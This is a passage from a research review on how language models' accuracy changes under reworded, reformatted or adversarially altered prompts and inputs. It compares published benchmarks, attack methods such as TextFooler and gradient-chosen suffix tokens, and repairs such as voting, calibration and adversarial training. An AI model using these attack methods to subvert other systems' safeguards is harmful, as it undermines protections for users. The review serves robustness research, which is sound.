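Newer models also benefit from solved examples when the rewordings were not chosen to hurt performance. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 on 11 datasets, each with 5 to 15 instruction wordings. They used Rouge-L, which scores overlap with the expected answer from 0 to 1. Adding four solved examples raised the score for the worst wording from 0.191 to 0.469 and for the best from 0.640 to 0.769, which shrank the gap between them by a third.

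*Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) divides prompts into a role, a directive, additional information, an output format and examples, and attacks each separately. Across GPT-4o and four other models, attack success rates differed between components.

### Changing only the format

PromptBench's attacks search for wording that lowers a model's accuracy. A milder test changes things that should not matter, such as spacing or capital letters. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found that such choices could change the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 by up to 76 points. A format's performance on one model was only weakly related to its performance on another, so comparing two models under a single format may favour one by accident.

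Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, repeated the test on stronger models. They took classification and multiple-choice tasks from the Natural Instructions collection and varied six elements of the format, including the case of field names, the separators and the numbering of options. One version of a task might begin with "Question:" and label its options "A)" and "B)", while another begins with "QUESTION-" and uses "1." and "2.". The instruction's wording stays the same, and the model receives two solved examples in the same format as the question.

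The table shows the spread, the difference in accuracy between a model's best and worst format on a task, averaged over ten tasks. The last two columns show results for a mitigation that takes the model's majority answer across several formats.

| Model | Accuracy, % | Spread, points | Accuracy with voting, % | Spread with voting, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 60.5 | 19.0 | – | – |
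| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 56.3 | 16.1 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 4.5 | 74.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 3.2 | 62.5 | 1.8 |

The two large models are four to five times steadier than the small ones, though they still varied by 8 to 10 points on some tasks. DeepSeek V3 was more accurate than GPT-4.1 but also more sensitive to format. Newer models have since replaced both, and the comparison covers only classification and multiple-choice tasks. It also samples formats instead of searching for bad ones, so the worst format could lower GPT-4.1's score by more than 3 points.

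Some of the small models' instability came from the method used to score their answers. Seleznyov and colleagues compared two methods on all 52 tasks in the study. In one, the model writes an answer and a program checks whether it exactly matches the correct one. In the other, the program picks the allowed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the second method raised accuracy from 55 to 66 per cent and cut the standard deviation across formats from 16 points to 1.5. With the first method, the model probably often wrote the right answer in a form that the program could not match.

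*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of ten instruction-tuned models, shows that small models differ widely in how much their SST-2 accuracy changes with the surface form, order, examples or framing of the prompt. The gap between the best and worst variants was 2.8 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, 8.4 for Phi-4-mini, 20.2 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 91.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The last model must have scored below 9 per cent on at least one variant, where guessing would give 50. It had probably stopped giving labels that the scoring program could read, since misjudging reviews is unlikely to produce such a low score.

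### Rewording the instruction

People phrase the same request in different ways, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews earlier studies of how this affects models. In one, Sun, Shaib and Wallace found that instruction-tuned models consistently did worse when valid instructions used phrasings absent from their training. In another, Cao and colleagues found a 45-point gap between the best and worst phrasings for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which scored 9.38 per cent with the worst. Mizrahi and colleagues found, across 20 models and 39 tasks, that changing the paraphrase could change how the models ranked.

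The largest recent test is IFEval++, which Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, presented at ACL 2026. It extends IFEval, a set of 541 requests with requirements a program can check, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words. Each input is just an instruction, with no separate sample to classify.

A language model wrote nine variants of each request. Three reword the request, and three add a compatible requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The last three change the requirement or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A second program screened out invalid variants. In a trial, it had caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed ones.

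A model gets credit for a request only if it passes every version in the group. Each column of the table includes the original request.

| Model | Original only | With 3 rewordings | With 3 added requirements | With 3 changed requirements or tasks | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
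| GPT-3.5, release 1106 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

Dong and colleagues emphasise the drop in score across all ten versions, which is 18 per cent of the original score for GPT-5 and 62 per cent for the smallest Qwen3. But only the rewordings test the same ability as PromptBench, since the other versions change the task or add to it. Rewording alone lowered GPT-5's score by 5.5 points and Llama 3.3's by only 3.2.

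Even those losses are partly a product of the scoring. A model that passed 95.9 per cent of all versions, with its failures falling at random, would pass four out of four only 84.6 per cent of the time and ten out of ten 66 per cent of the time. If wording made no difference, it would score 95.9 in every column. GPT-5's score of 90.4 on four versions is about halfway between these two cases, so its failures cluster on particular requests, but some still depend on wording.

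Small changes in the requirement can matter more. Dong and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 a set of 48 requests with word limits from 50 to 800. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made it fail many requests that it had passed.

Sadrieh's thesis examines where the variation comes from, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. It finds that a wording is rarely the best or the worst for all samples. The interaction between wording and sample accounts for 54 per cent of the variability on average, and for more than 70 per cent on ANLI. A model can therefore get the same ANLI score under two instructions while answering different items correctly.

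This differs from what PromptBench measures. It searches for a single change to the instruction that makes as many answers wrong as possible, and users rewording an instruction would probably seldom make such a change by chance.

### Repairs that leave the model unchanged

Zhu and colleagues suggested correcting an instruction's spelling, or having another model rephrase it, before giving it to the target model. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) examines a similar method, self-denoising, in which a language model cleans up the damaged instruction.

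Seleznyov and colleagues tried voting over several formats on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. It reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, and by at least 44 per cent in nine of them. Accuracy hardly changed, so voting makes the result more predictable without making the model better at the task. It also requires running the model once for each format. An earlier version, which averages the probabilities from each format instead of counting votes, lowered accuracy on small models because one bad format could pull the average down.

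A cheaper repair, batch calibration, corrects a model's general leaning towards one answer. Some formats make a model favour "positive", say, whatever the review says. The method measures this leaning over a batch of B samples and subtracts it:

corrected score of label y for sample x = log p(y | x) − (1/B) Σ log p(y | xᵢ)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to label y, and the sum runs over the batch. The label with the highest corrected score becomes the answer. If "positive" receives a high probability on every sample, its average is also high, and the subtraction cancels the advantage. Batch calibration raised accuracy on all eight open models and significantly narrowed the spread on six. However, the method assumes that the labels are about equally common. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label account for 90 per cent of the samples, its performance fell more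 than that of any other method. It also needs the model's probabilities, which commercial providers do not always supply.

Ngweta (2025), in *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format*, changes the solved examples instead, writing each in a different style so that the model is less likely to associate a style with an answer. The paper reports less sensitivity to format and higher overall performance. The method adds almost no overhead, but it only helps when the instruction already includes examples.

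Dong and colleagues let a model answer several times and kept any answer that passed a program's check. With three attempts, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 overtook Llama 3.3 on the ten-version score, and the benefit levelled off at around 12 attempts. The method needs a program that can check whether an answer is good. Such a program is easy to write for a word limit, but for sentiment or inference it would already need the correct label.

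### Training on many wordings

Another approach is to train the model on many wordings of each task. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared several ways of doing this on four base models, two Llama and two Qwen. They trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others, including all three rounds of ANLI. The table compares training on one wording per dataset with training on all available wordings in random order. The scores are again Rouge-L.

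| Model | Training | Average wording | Best wording | Worst wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | one wording | 0.479 | 0.629 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | many wordings | 0.531 | 0.623 | 0.310 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | one wording | 0.634 | 0.753 | 0.416 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | many wordings | 0.668 | 0.770 | 0.485 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | one wording | 0.639 | 0.730 | 0.519 |
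| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | many wordings | 0.642 | 0.721 | 0.458 |

The smallest Llama's score on its worst wording rose by almost half, while its score on the best wording did not change. Llama 3.1's score on its worst wording fell. Ordering the training data so that each batch contained only one wording per dataset raised the smallest Llama's score on its worst wording further, to 0.363. With every method, a gap of 40 to 57 per cent of performance remained between the best and worst wordings.

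The study also tested two more elaborate methods. Contrastive instruction tuning (CoIN) adds a term to the training loss that makes the model's internal representations more similar for different wordings of the same request, and less similar for requests that look alike but mean different things. Consistency training (PPCL) penalises the model when two wordings of the same request lead to different output probabilities. CoIN had the best average score on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. On the other three models, simple training on varied wordings matched or beat both methods on Rouge-L.

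CoIN's loss term separated same-meaning from different-meaning requests, but mainly in the words of the answer, where the term acts. There the separation was 0.74 to 0.79 on a similarity scale, compared with at most 0.063 for any other method. At the end of the instruction, before any answer exists, CoIN's advantage shrank to 0.03 or less on the Qwen models and disappeared on the Llama models. A model in use has only the instruction and the sample, so the separation comes too late to help. Sadrieh and Štefánik used CoIN's recommended settings without tuning them, so better settings might narrow the gap.

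Seleznyov and colleagues found a similar result for format changes. Fine-tuning small models on varied formats raised accuracy well above any method without training, but it narrowed the spread significantly on only one model in eight. Adding a consistency penalty gave lower accuracy and a wider spread than fine-tuning on varied formats alone.

Varied wordings may help less than expected partly because they interfere with each other. Each training example pushes every weight in the model slightly up or down. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that different wordings of the same example pushed 57 to 64 per cent of the weights in opposing directions, so part of the learning cancels out when one batch mixes them. Sadrieh's thesis tests a remedy borrowed from methods for merging models. For each weight, the method finds the direction in which most wordings push it and averages only the pushes in that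 direction. On fully fine-tuned models, this nearly halved the variation in each sample's result between wordings, with little loss of accuracy.

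## Which does more damage, a perturbed instruction or a perturbed input?

In the study that compares the two most directly, GPT-4 lost about 13 per cent of its clean score when researchers altered the input and 4 per cent when they altered the instruction. The worst altered instructions did far more damage than the average one. Some left GPT-4 with 2 per cent accuracy or less on tasks where guessing would give about 50 per cent, probably because it had stopped doing the task the scoring program was checking.

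### One instruction, many samples

One argument that perturbed instructions do more damage is that a misspelt instruction can spoil the answer to every sample it is used with, while a misspelt sample can spoil only one answer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a perturbed instruction "arguably has a larger impact", and *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* makes the same argument. Some requests, such as "Write a story about a fox", also contain no sample, so only the instruction can be perturbed.

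The number of samples a perturbation affects does not show how far accuracy falls. AdvGLUE alters each sample separately, while PromptBench runs one altered instruction on a whole set of unaltered samples. Both report accuracy over the whole set. If each attack lowers accuracy by 10 points, users get the same number of extra wrong answers, but the attacker needs one search to alter the instruction and hundreds to alter the samples.

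Against this, developers can test an instruction before anyone uses it. Someone building a review classifier can try several wordings on labelled reviews and keep the best. With 100 labelled reviews, chance typically moves a score near 90 per cent by about 3 points, so a wording that has lost 20 points is easy to spot. The reviews themselves arrive later, from strangers. (In a chat window this contrast disappears, because the same person types the instruction and the text.)

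Perturbed instructions also take less work to repair than perturbed inputs, because a developer has to repair an instruction only once. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) used DeepWordBug and TextFooler to find damaging changes to instructions for Flan-T5-large and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, then had a model restore the original wording. This cut the performance drop rate by 42 per cent, or by 59 per cent when the repairing model was fine-tuned and could revise its own output up to five times. With the fine-tuned version, TextFooler's changes still lowered the score by 7 per cent of its clean value, compared with 17 per cent without repair.

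Inputs can be repaired too, but this takes more computation. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, altered only the questions in six sets of arithmetic problems. Average accuracy fell from 84.3 to 77.5 per cent with scrambled letters, and to 58.9 per cent when each question gained an irrelevant sentence, such as the price of a clock in a problem about ages. They then had a model correct each question and answer it under an automatically optimised instruction, which raised the two scores to 82.2 and 74.0 per cent. Some of that recovery may come from the better instruction, and the correction needs an extra model call for every question.

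### GPT-4 with both parts attacked

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues tested altered instructions and altered samples together. GPT-4 answered the AdvGLUE development samples with an unaltered instruction and with instructions altered by each of the seven PromptBench attacks. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Instruction | Samples | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
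| unaltered | unaltered | 96.10 | 78.23 | 81.05 | 64.50 | 87.54 | 81.48 |
| unaltered | AdvGLUE | 63.51 | 70.51 | 63.64 | 62.84 | 74.07 | 66.91 |
| CheckList | AdvGLUE | 69.59 | 66.67 | 57.85 | 56.08 | 72.84 | 64.61 |
| DeepWordBug | AdvGLUE | 66.22 | 61.54 | 59.50 | 61.49 | 72.84 | 64.32 |
| StressTest | AdvGLUE | 50.68 | 56.41 | 59.50 | 59.46 | 76.54 | 60.52 |
| TextBugger | AdvGLUE | 58.78 | 44.87 | 47.93 | 60.81 | 76.54 | 57.79 |
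| Semantic | AdvGLUE | 0.00 | 38.46 | 48.76 | 65.54 | 41.98 | 38.95 |
| BERT-ATTACK | AdvGLUE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 27.27 | 24.32 | 71.60 | 24.64 |
| TextFooler | AdvGLUE | 2.03 | 1.28 | 46.28 | 4.05 | 0.00 | 10.73 |

The altered samples alone lowered scores by 14.57 points. Beyond that, misspellings, random strings and truisms in the instruction lowered scores by 5 points on average, while the other three attacks, which replace or reword the instruction's words, lowered them by 42. On film reviews the random string seemed to help, with GPT-4 getting 103 of 148 right instead of 94.

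The table has no row for altered instructions with unaltered samples, so it cannot show what the instruction attacks would have done alone. However, no task lost more than 33 points to the altered samples, while several altered instructions eliminated nearly every correct answer on a task.

### Scores that guessing cannot produce

With instructions perturbed by TextFooler, GPT-4 got 3 of 148 film reviews right, 1 of 78 question pairs and none of the 81 RTE items. Guessing at random, or calling every review positive, would get about 74 reviews right. Accuracy this far below chance on two-way tasks must come from something other than poor judgment.

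Suppose that a share u of the answers is invalid and that the model is right on a share a of the rest. Then

accuracy = (1 − u) × a

If the valid answers are at least as accurate as guesses, at least half of them are correct. An accuracy of 0.02 then means that at least 96% of all answers were invalid.

The exception is an instruction whose meaning has changed, because a model can then give valid labels that are consistently wrong. The volunteers who checked Zhu and colleagues' instructions rejected one in which "provide your response to the multiple-choice question" had become "prescribes your rebuttal to the multiple-choice item". A model that takes "rebuttal" literally might argue against the right option. Rewording can also change the labels a model uses. If it leads GPT-4 to answer "favourable" instead of "positive", a program looking for "positive" will mark a correct judgement as an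 error. The published scores do not show whether errors came from a changed meaning or an unrecognised label.

In a task failure, the model does not do the task as the tester defined it, and instead gives an invalid answer or follows a different request. In a misjudgement, it does the task but picks the wrong label. Zhu and colleagues give examples of both but do not count them.

A 10-point loss from misjudgement may be worse in practice than a 10-point loss from invalid answers. A program can detect an answer that is not an allowed label and ask again, but it has no such check for a review wrongly labelled "positive".

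Another result casts doubt on the lowest scores. On unaltered RTE samples, altering the instructions lowered GPT-4's score by an average of 3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points across runs. A single total loss among the 84 possible combinations of attack and instruction would have pushed that deviation above 10 points. So either GPT-4's RTE score collapses only when both the instructions and the samples are altered, or the appendix used different instructions from the main test. The latter seems more likely, since GPT-4 got 74 per cent of the same RTE samples right with a sound instruction.

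### Switching each part between clean and altered

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu and colleagues, final version March 2026) fills the gap in that table. It splits a query into an instruction, solved examples and a sample, and makes each part either clean or adversarial. Without examples, this gives four conditions: both parts clean, only the instruction altered, only the sample altered, or both altered. With three solved examples, it gives eight.

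The altered instructions are the ones from PromptBench that did the most damage to surrogate models such as T5 and UL2. The clean samples come from GLUE and the altered ones from AdvGLUE. The altered instructions and the altered samples are therefore both transfer attacks on the models tested. Liu and colleagues raised the probability of the allowed labels and let the models write only one token (a word or part of a word), which should keep most invalid answers out of the results.

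The next table averages their published performance drop rates over the five tasks. It covers four releases of GPT-4 and three each of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's release 1106 has its own column because it behaved differently.

| What is altered | GPT-3.5, releases 0613 and 0125 | GPT-3.5, release 1106 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No examples** | | | | |
| instruction | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
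| sample | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| both | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| **Three examples** | | | | |
| instruction | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| examples | −0.01 | −0.15 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| sample | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| all three | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o lost three to four times as much to altered samples as to altered instructions. When both were altered, the loss was roughly the sum of the two separate losses, so there is little sign of an interaction large enough to explain GPT-4's zero on RTE. Solved examples almost removed the damage from altered instructions, which they had also helped to reduce in PromptBench. They barely changed the damage from altered samples, since they do not help a model read a distorted film review.

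Altering the examples themselves did little damage on average, except on QNLI, where the two later GPT-4 releases lost just over a fifth of their score.

Release 1106 of GPT-3.5 is the only case where perturbing the instruction did more damage than perturbing the input, and this looks like a failure to perform the task. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 18.9 per cent on unaltered film reviews, compared with 87.4 for the release before it and 74.2 for the one after. Altered instructions lowered its score to 3.8. Liu and colleagues found that its outputs often ignored the required response format. With three solved examples in the prompt, altered instructions reduced its film review score by 8 per cent instead of 79, which would be unlikely if the model were simply poor at judging the reviews.

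RTE is the least reliable part of these results. With three examples, all four GPT-4 releases lost 0.197 to altered samples and 0.000 to altered instructions. Losses identical to three decimals mean the releases gave the same answers, most likely one label for every item. With RTE excluded, GPT-4 given examples still loses more to altered samples (0.11) than to altered instructions (0.02). Much of the loss to altered samples again comes from film reviews. Without examples, GPT-4's releases lost 26 to 46 per cent on film reviews and at most 4 per cent on QQP.

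### Llama and Qwen

The same tables are much harder to use for the open models. With three examples and only the samples altered, the 13 Llama models did better on the altered samples than on the clean ones in 48 of 65 comparisons. The original 7-billion-parameter Llama scored 63 per cent higher on altered film reviews than on clean ones. Since no score can exceed 100, it got at most 61 per cent of the clean reviews right, and results from a model that weak on the clean task are weak evidence about robustness.

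The instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 shows a stranger result on QNLI. With all three parts altered, it scored more than seven times its clean score, so its clean accuracy was below 14 per cent on a two-way task. Liu and colleagues point to the label "not_entailment", which the models split into five tokens when the test allowed only one. In another of their tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 scored 1.9 per cent on RTE and 5.3 on QNLI, probably for the same reason. These low scores are task failures caused by the way the test reads answers, not by an attack.

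Liu and colleagues conclude that Qwen models are more vulnerable to altered samples than to other altered content. They base this on the tests with examples, where they report that altered samples lowered the score in 12 of 20 comparisons for the smallest models, 9 of 15 for the middle size and 8 of 15 for the largest. These are small majorities, and the paper's tables of drop rates show fewer losses when only the samples are altered, with 8 of 20, 7 of 15 and 8 of 15, or 23 of 50 in total.

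Which perturbation does more damage depends almost entirely on the task. All ten Qwen models did better on altered film reviews than on clean ones, by 26 to 67 per cent. On RTE, nine of the ten did worse on altered inputs, with an average loss of 28 per cent, compared with 11 per cent when only the instruction was altered. On MNLI, the losses were 3 per cent for altered inputs and zero for altered instructions. So the Qwen results point in the same direction as GPT-4's on two tasks, but the label problem makes RTE weak evidence.

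### Why the comparisons disagree

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that perturbed instructions do more damage, while Liu and colleagues' suggest that perturbed samples do. The disagreement is partly due to the source of the altered instructions. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on instructions found by a search against ChatGPT, a close relative, while Liu and colleagues used instructions from more distantly related surrogate models, and these transfer less well. The AdvGLUE samples were also developed against other models, so neither kind of attack was optimized against GPT-4 itself. A direct search for either kind would probably increase the losses.

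The searches also have different amounts of freedom. PromptBench must find one alteration δ for the whole dataset, while a sample attack can choose a new one for each text. Even if an attacker were changing the same instruction in both cases, the shared alteration could never do more damage than separate ones:

max over δ of Σᵢ L( f([P + δ, xᵢ]), yᵢ )  ≤  Σᵢ max over δ of L( f([P + δ, xᵢ]), yᵢ )

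L is again the loss the attacker wants to raise. The left side uses one δ for all samples, while the right side chooses the most damaging δ for each sample, which handicaps instruction attacks. The search budgets are similar, at about 100 queries per sample for PromptBench and 166 per film review for TextFooler.

Differences in quality control, by contrast, make instruction attacks look stronger. A spoilt item that slipped past AdvGLUE's checks would change the development set score by less than 0.2 points, whereas one instruction that no longer describes the task can reduce a whole dataset's score to zero. Removing the kinds of instruction that Zhu and colleagues' volunteers rejected barely changed the averages, but the GPT-4 table shows single results, which one such instruction can change a great deal.

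### Tests that treat the parts alike

A fair comparison would apply the same edits, with the same effort, to each part of the query. The closest attempt, *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025), makes the same five changes to each component of a prompt: inserting special characters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, rewriting a sentence, and deleting the component. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and three open models were most vulnerable to changes in the directive, which states the task, and in the additional information. Changes to the role and the output format did less damage.

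This supports Zhu and colleagues' view that the task statement is a weak point, but with reservations. Deleting the directive removes the task, so a wrong answer afterwards is hardly a failure of robustness. The researchers also kept only the fifth of the altered prompts that were least probable under a language model relative to the originals, which selects the strongest distortions. The test includes medical questions, translation and code, but it has no GLUE task and does not treat the text to be classified as a separate component.

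*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with milder changes that had to leave the correct answer intact. A language model and human experts checked a sample of the altered prompts and found that 99.8 per cent kept all the crucial information. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost to the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks with no examples in the prompt.

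| Model | Typing errors, split or merged words | Special characters around the prompt | Added personas or emotional phrases | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

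Special characters around the prompt reduced the two small models' performance about twice as much as typing errors did, even though they left every word intact. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 the order was reversed, and damage to the words themselves hurt performance most. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a similar pattern in Liu and colleagues' tests, where they handled a clumsy request much better than a distorted text. The comparison is loose because *Brittlebench* does not separate the instruction from the question. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and Romanou and colleagues expect it to do better with more.

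A study could answer this question for current models by running the same direct search, with the same number of queries, first on the instruction and then on the input for the same GLUE items. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

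## Do larger, instruction-tuned or newer models resist better?

PromptBench's altered instructions cut GPT-4's score by 8 per cent and Vicuna's by 69 per cent. The two models differ in size, training and age, so this comparison cannot show which of these mattered. Tests within one model family separate these factors better because they change fewer at a time. In these tests, larger models were usually more accurate under attack but did not reliably lose a smaller share of their clean score. Instruction tuning helped most when it had covered the tested tasks, and newer releases were often no better than older ones. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy, but in one test it made typing errors more harmful.

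Accuracy under attack and the drop from clean accuracy can rank models differently. Liu and colleagues tested two releases of GPT-3.5 on film reviews, with no solved examples in the prompt. The June 2023 release classified 87.4 per cent of the clean reviews correctly and lost 38.5 per cent of that score on AdvGLUE's altered reviews. The January 2024 release started at 74.2 per cent and lost 28.0 per cent. The newer release looks more robust by its drop rate, but only because it did worse on clean reviews. Both got about 53 or 54 per cent of the altered reviews right.

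### Size

Llama 2 chat comes in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data with the same methods. Zhu and colleagues attacked the instructions of all three on film reviews and on CoLA, the grammar test. With clean instructions, the largest model usually scored highest, but under some attacks a smaller model overtook it. In those cases the larger model lost more points, so it was less robust despite being better at the task. Zhu and colleagues conclude that larger models are typically more robust, with exceptions. However, their charts show accuracy, and a larger model may score higher under attack only because it started with a higher score.

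Gupta and colleagues' fine-tuned classifiers avoid that problem because their clean scores are nearly the same. They trained 19 models from five families, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, to recognise duplicate questions, and all of them scored above 89 per cent on the ordinary QQP test. They then gave the models 53 small CheckList tests. Some of these check a basic skill, such as handling negation, and others check that the answer stays the same after a change that should not matter, such as a typing error. The smallest OPT model scored only 51 per cent on CheckList.

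Within each family, CheckList scores generally rose with size and then levelled off. The two largest T5 models, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, did better than the smaller ones. But on several tests, accuracy fell by 10 per cent from one size to the next, and on seven of the 53 tests, no model scored above 60 per cent. Llama 2 and Tülu 2, two newer models with 13 billion parameters, did not improve on T5's results after the same training. The gap between clean and CheckList scores therefore narrowed with size but did not close. Size also had a mixed effect on inference, where the larger of the two OLMo 3 models was 10 points ahead of the smaller one on ANLI but level with it on MNLI.

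Better training data can also reduce the loss of accuracy. Gupta and colleagues trained the largest T5 on WANLI, an inference dataset of higher quality than the older ones. It scored only 78.3 per cent on WANLI's own test, but it held up on every part of HANS, a set of inference problems designed to mislead models. The best models trained on the older datasets scored about 92 per cent on their own tests but lost around 21 points on two of HANS's three parts.

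Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested the effect of size most directly. They turned two families of open models into classifiers, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Their main attack adds ten tokens to the end of a text, using the model's gradients to choose the tokens that push it hardest towards the wrong label. Because it searches separately for every text, it is much stronger than AdvGLUE's fixed examples. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the clean text correctly. The table shows three of the six tasks for Pythia.

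| Task | Clean accuracy, smallest model | Clean accuracy, largest model | Effect of size on attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 86.1% | 95.5% | fell from almost 100% to under 20% |
| Spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | rose between 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% | no clear change |

On film reviews, larger models were more accurate and harder to fool. On the word-length task, they were more accurate but no harder to fool. On spam, even the smallest model was almost always right, and a model 54 times larger was easier to fool. Size helped the Qwen2.5 models somewhat on film reviews and on judging which reply is less harmful, but not on spam. Howe and colleagues mention an earlier study by Yang and others that found some benefit from size against word substitutions. AdvGLUE's attacks are more like word substitutions than like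 strings of optimised tokens.

Size helped more consistently when the models had practised on attacks. In adversarial training, the researchers repeat three steps:

1. They attack the current model and add 200 successful or attempted attack texts to a pool.
2. They draw a training set of 1,000 texts from this pool and from clean data.
3. They train the model on that set and start again with the updated model.

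After five rounds of training, attack success on several tasks had fallen from above 90 per cent to below 20. With more rounds it fell below 5 per cent for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same level, but they used more computing power overall because each round required more. Large models that started out more robust kept their advantage, but training did not increase it.

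Larger models were better at applying adversarial training to a slightly different attack. When Howe and colleagues inserted the tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the tokens came at the start. Attackers had the advantage at every model size, though it shrank as the models grew. If the developer doubled the computing power spent on adversarial training, the attacker could keep succeeding 2 per cent of the time with less than double their own previous computing power.

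These results suggest that the benefit of size depends on what the model was trained on. Models fine-tuned only on an ordinary task are a closer match for those tested on AdvGLUE and PromptBench, since developers probably focus adversarial training on harmful requests. Refusing such requests was also the only task on which larger Qwen2.5 models were always harder to attack. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training these models had received.

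Size seems to help more against typing errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped neighbouring letters in one in ten words of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 69.8 to 42.0 per cent, losing two fifths of its score. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 fell from 95 to 79 per cent on a sample of 100 questions, losing about a sixth. The larger model was also a newer release, so size may not explain all of the difference.

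In Liu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen models lost a larger share of their clean score on altered samples than the 7- or 8-billion-parameter models of the same generation in 9 of 15 comparisons, with one tie, when the prompts contained no examples. Because of the label problems on RTE and QNLI, this is weak evidence that larger models are less robust, but it doesn't suggest that they are more robust.

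### Instruction tuning

Zhu and colleagues found that the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 consistently did better than the base version when the instruction was attacked. Chat versions also follow clean instructions better, so this comparison again mixes accuracy with robustness.

The table shows Liu and colleagues' drop rates, the share of the clean score that Llama 2 models lost on AdvGLUE samples with a clean instruction. It leaves out RTE and QNLI, where most of the models seem to have given the same answer to every sample, and film reviews, where all but one of the models scored higher on altered reviews than on clean ones.

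| Llama 2 version | MNLI, no examples | MNLI, three examples | QQP, no examples | QQP, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, base | 0.122 | 0.062 | −0.033 | 0.089 |
| 7 billion, chat | −0.083 | −0.062 | −0.036 | −0.189 |
| 13 billion, base | 0.169 | 0.099 | 0.061 | 0.069 |
| 13 billion, chat | 0.021 | 0.102 | −0.012 | −0.338 |
| 70 billion, base | 0.232 | 0.008 | 0.047 | −0.140 |
| 70 billion, chat | −0.030 | 0.013 | 0.032 | 0.275 |

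Without examples, the chat version lost a smaller share than the base version in all six pairs, though sometimes the difference was slight. The difference was largest on MNLI, where the base models lost 12 to 23 per cent and the chat models at most 2. The base models' MNLI losses also grew with size. When the instructions were altered, the chat version lost less in 14 of 15 comparisons over the five tasks.

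Adding three solved examples to the prompt removed much of this advantage. The 13-billion-parameter base and chat models were then equal on MNLI, and the 70-billion chat model lost 28 per cent on QQP, where its base version gained 14 per cent. Examples show a base model what the task is, and instruction tuning gives some of the same help when the prompt has no examples. Many of the reported drops are negative, meaning the model did better on altered text. These results should be read with caution because the model was probably doing poorly on the clean text.

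The Flan models are the strongest evidence that instruction tuning improves robustness. Flan-T5-large has only 0.8 billion parameters, yet PromptBench's attacks reduced its performance less than ChatGPT's, and Zhu and colleagues found no clear relation between size and robustness across the models they tested. The Flan models may have resisted better because they had already trained on these tasks. Google tuned them on a large collection of standard language datasets, which very probably included most of GLUE. Gupta and colleagues note that Flan-T5's tuning data included the training data for all but one of the datasets on which they tested the 11-billion-parameter version.

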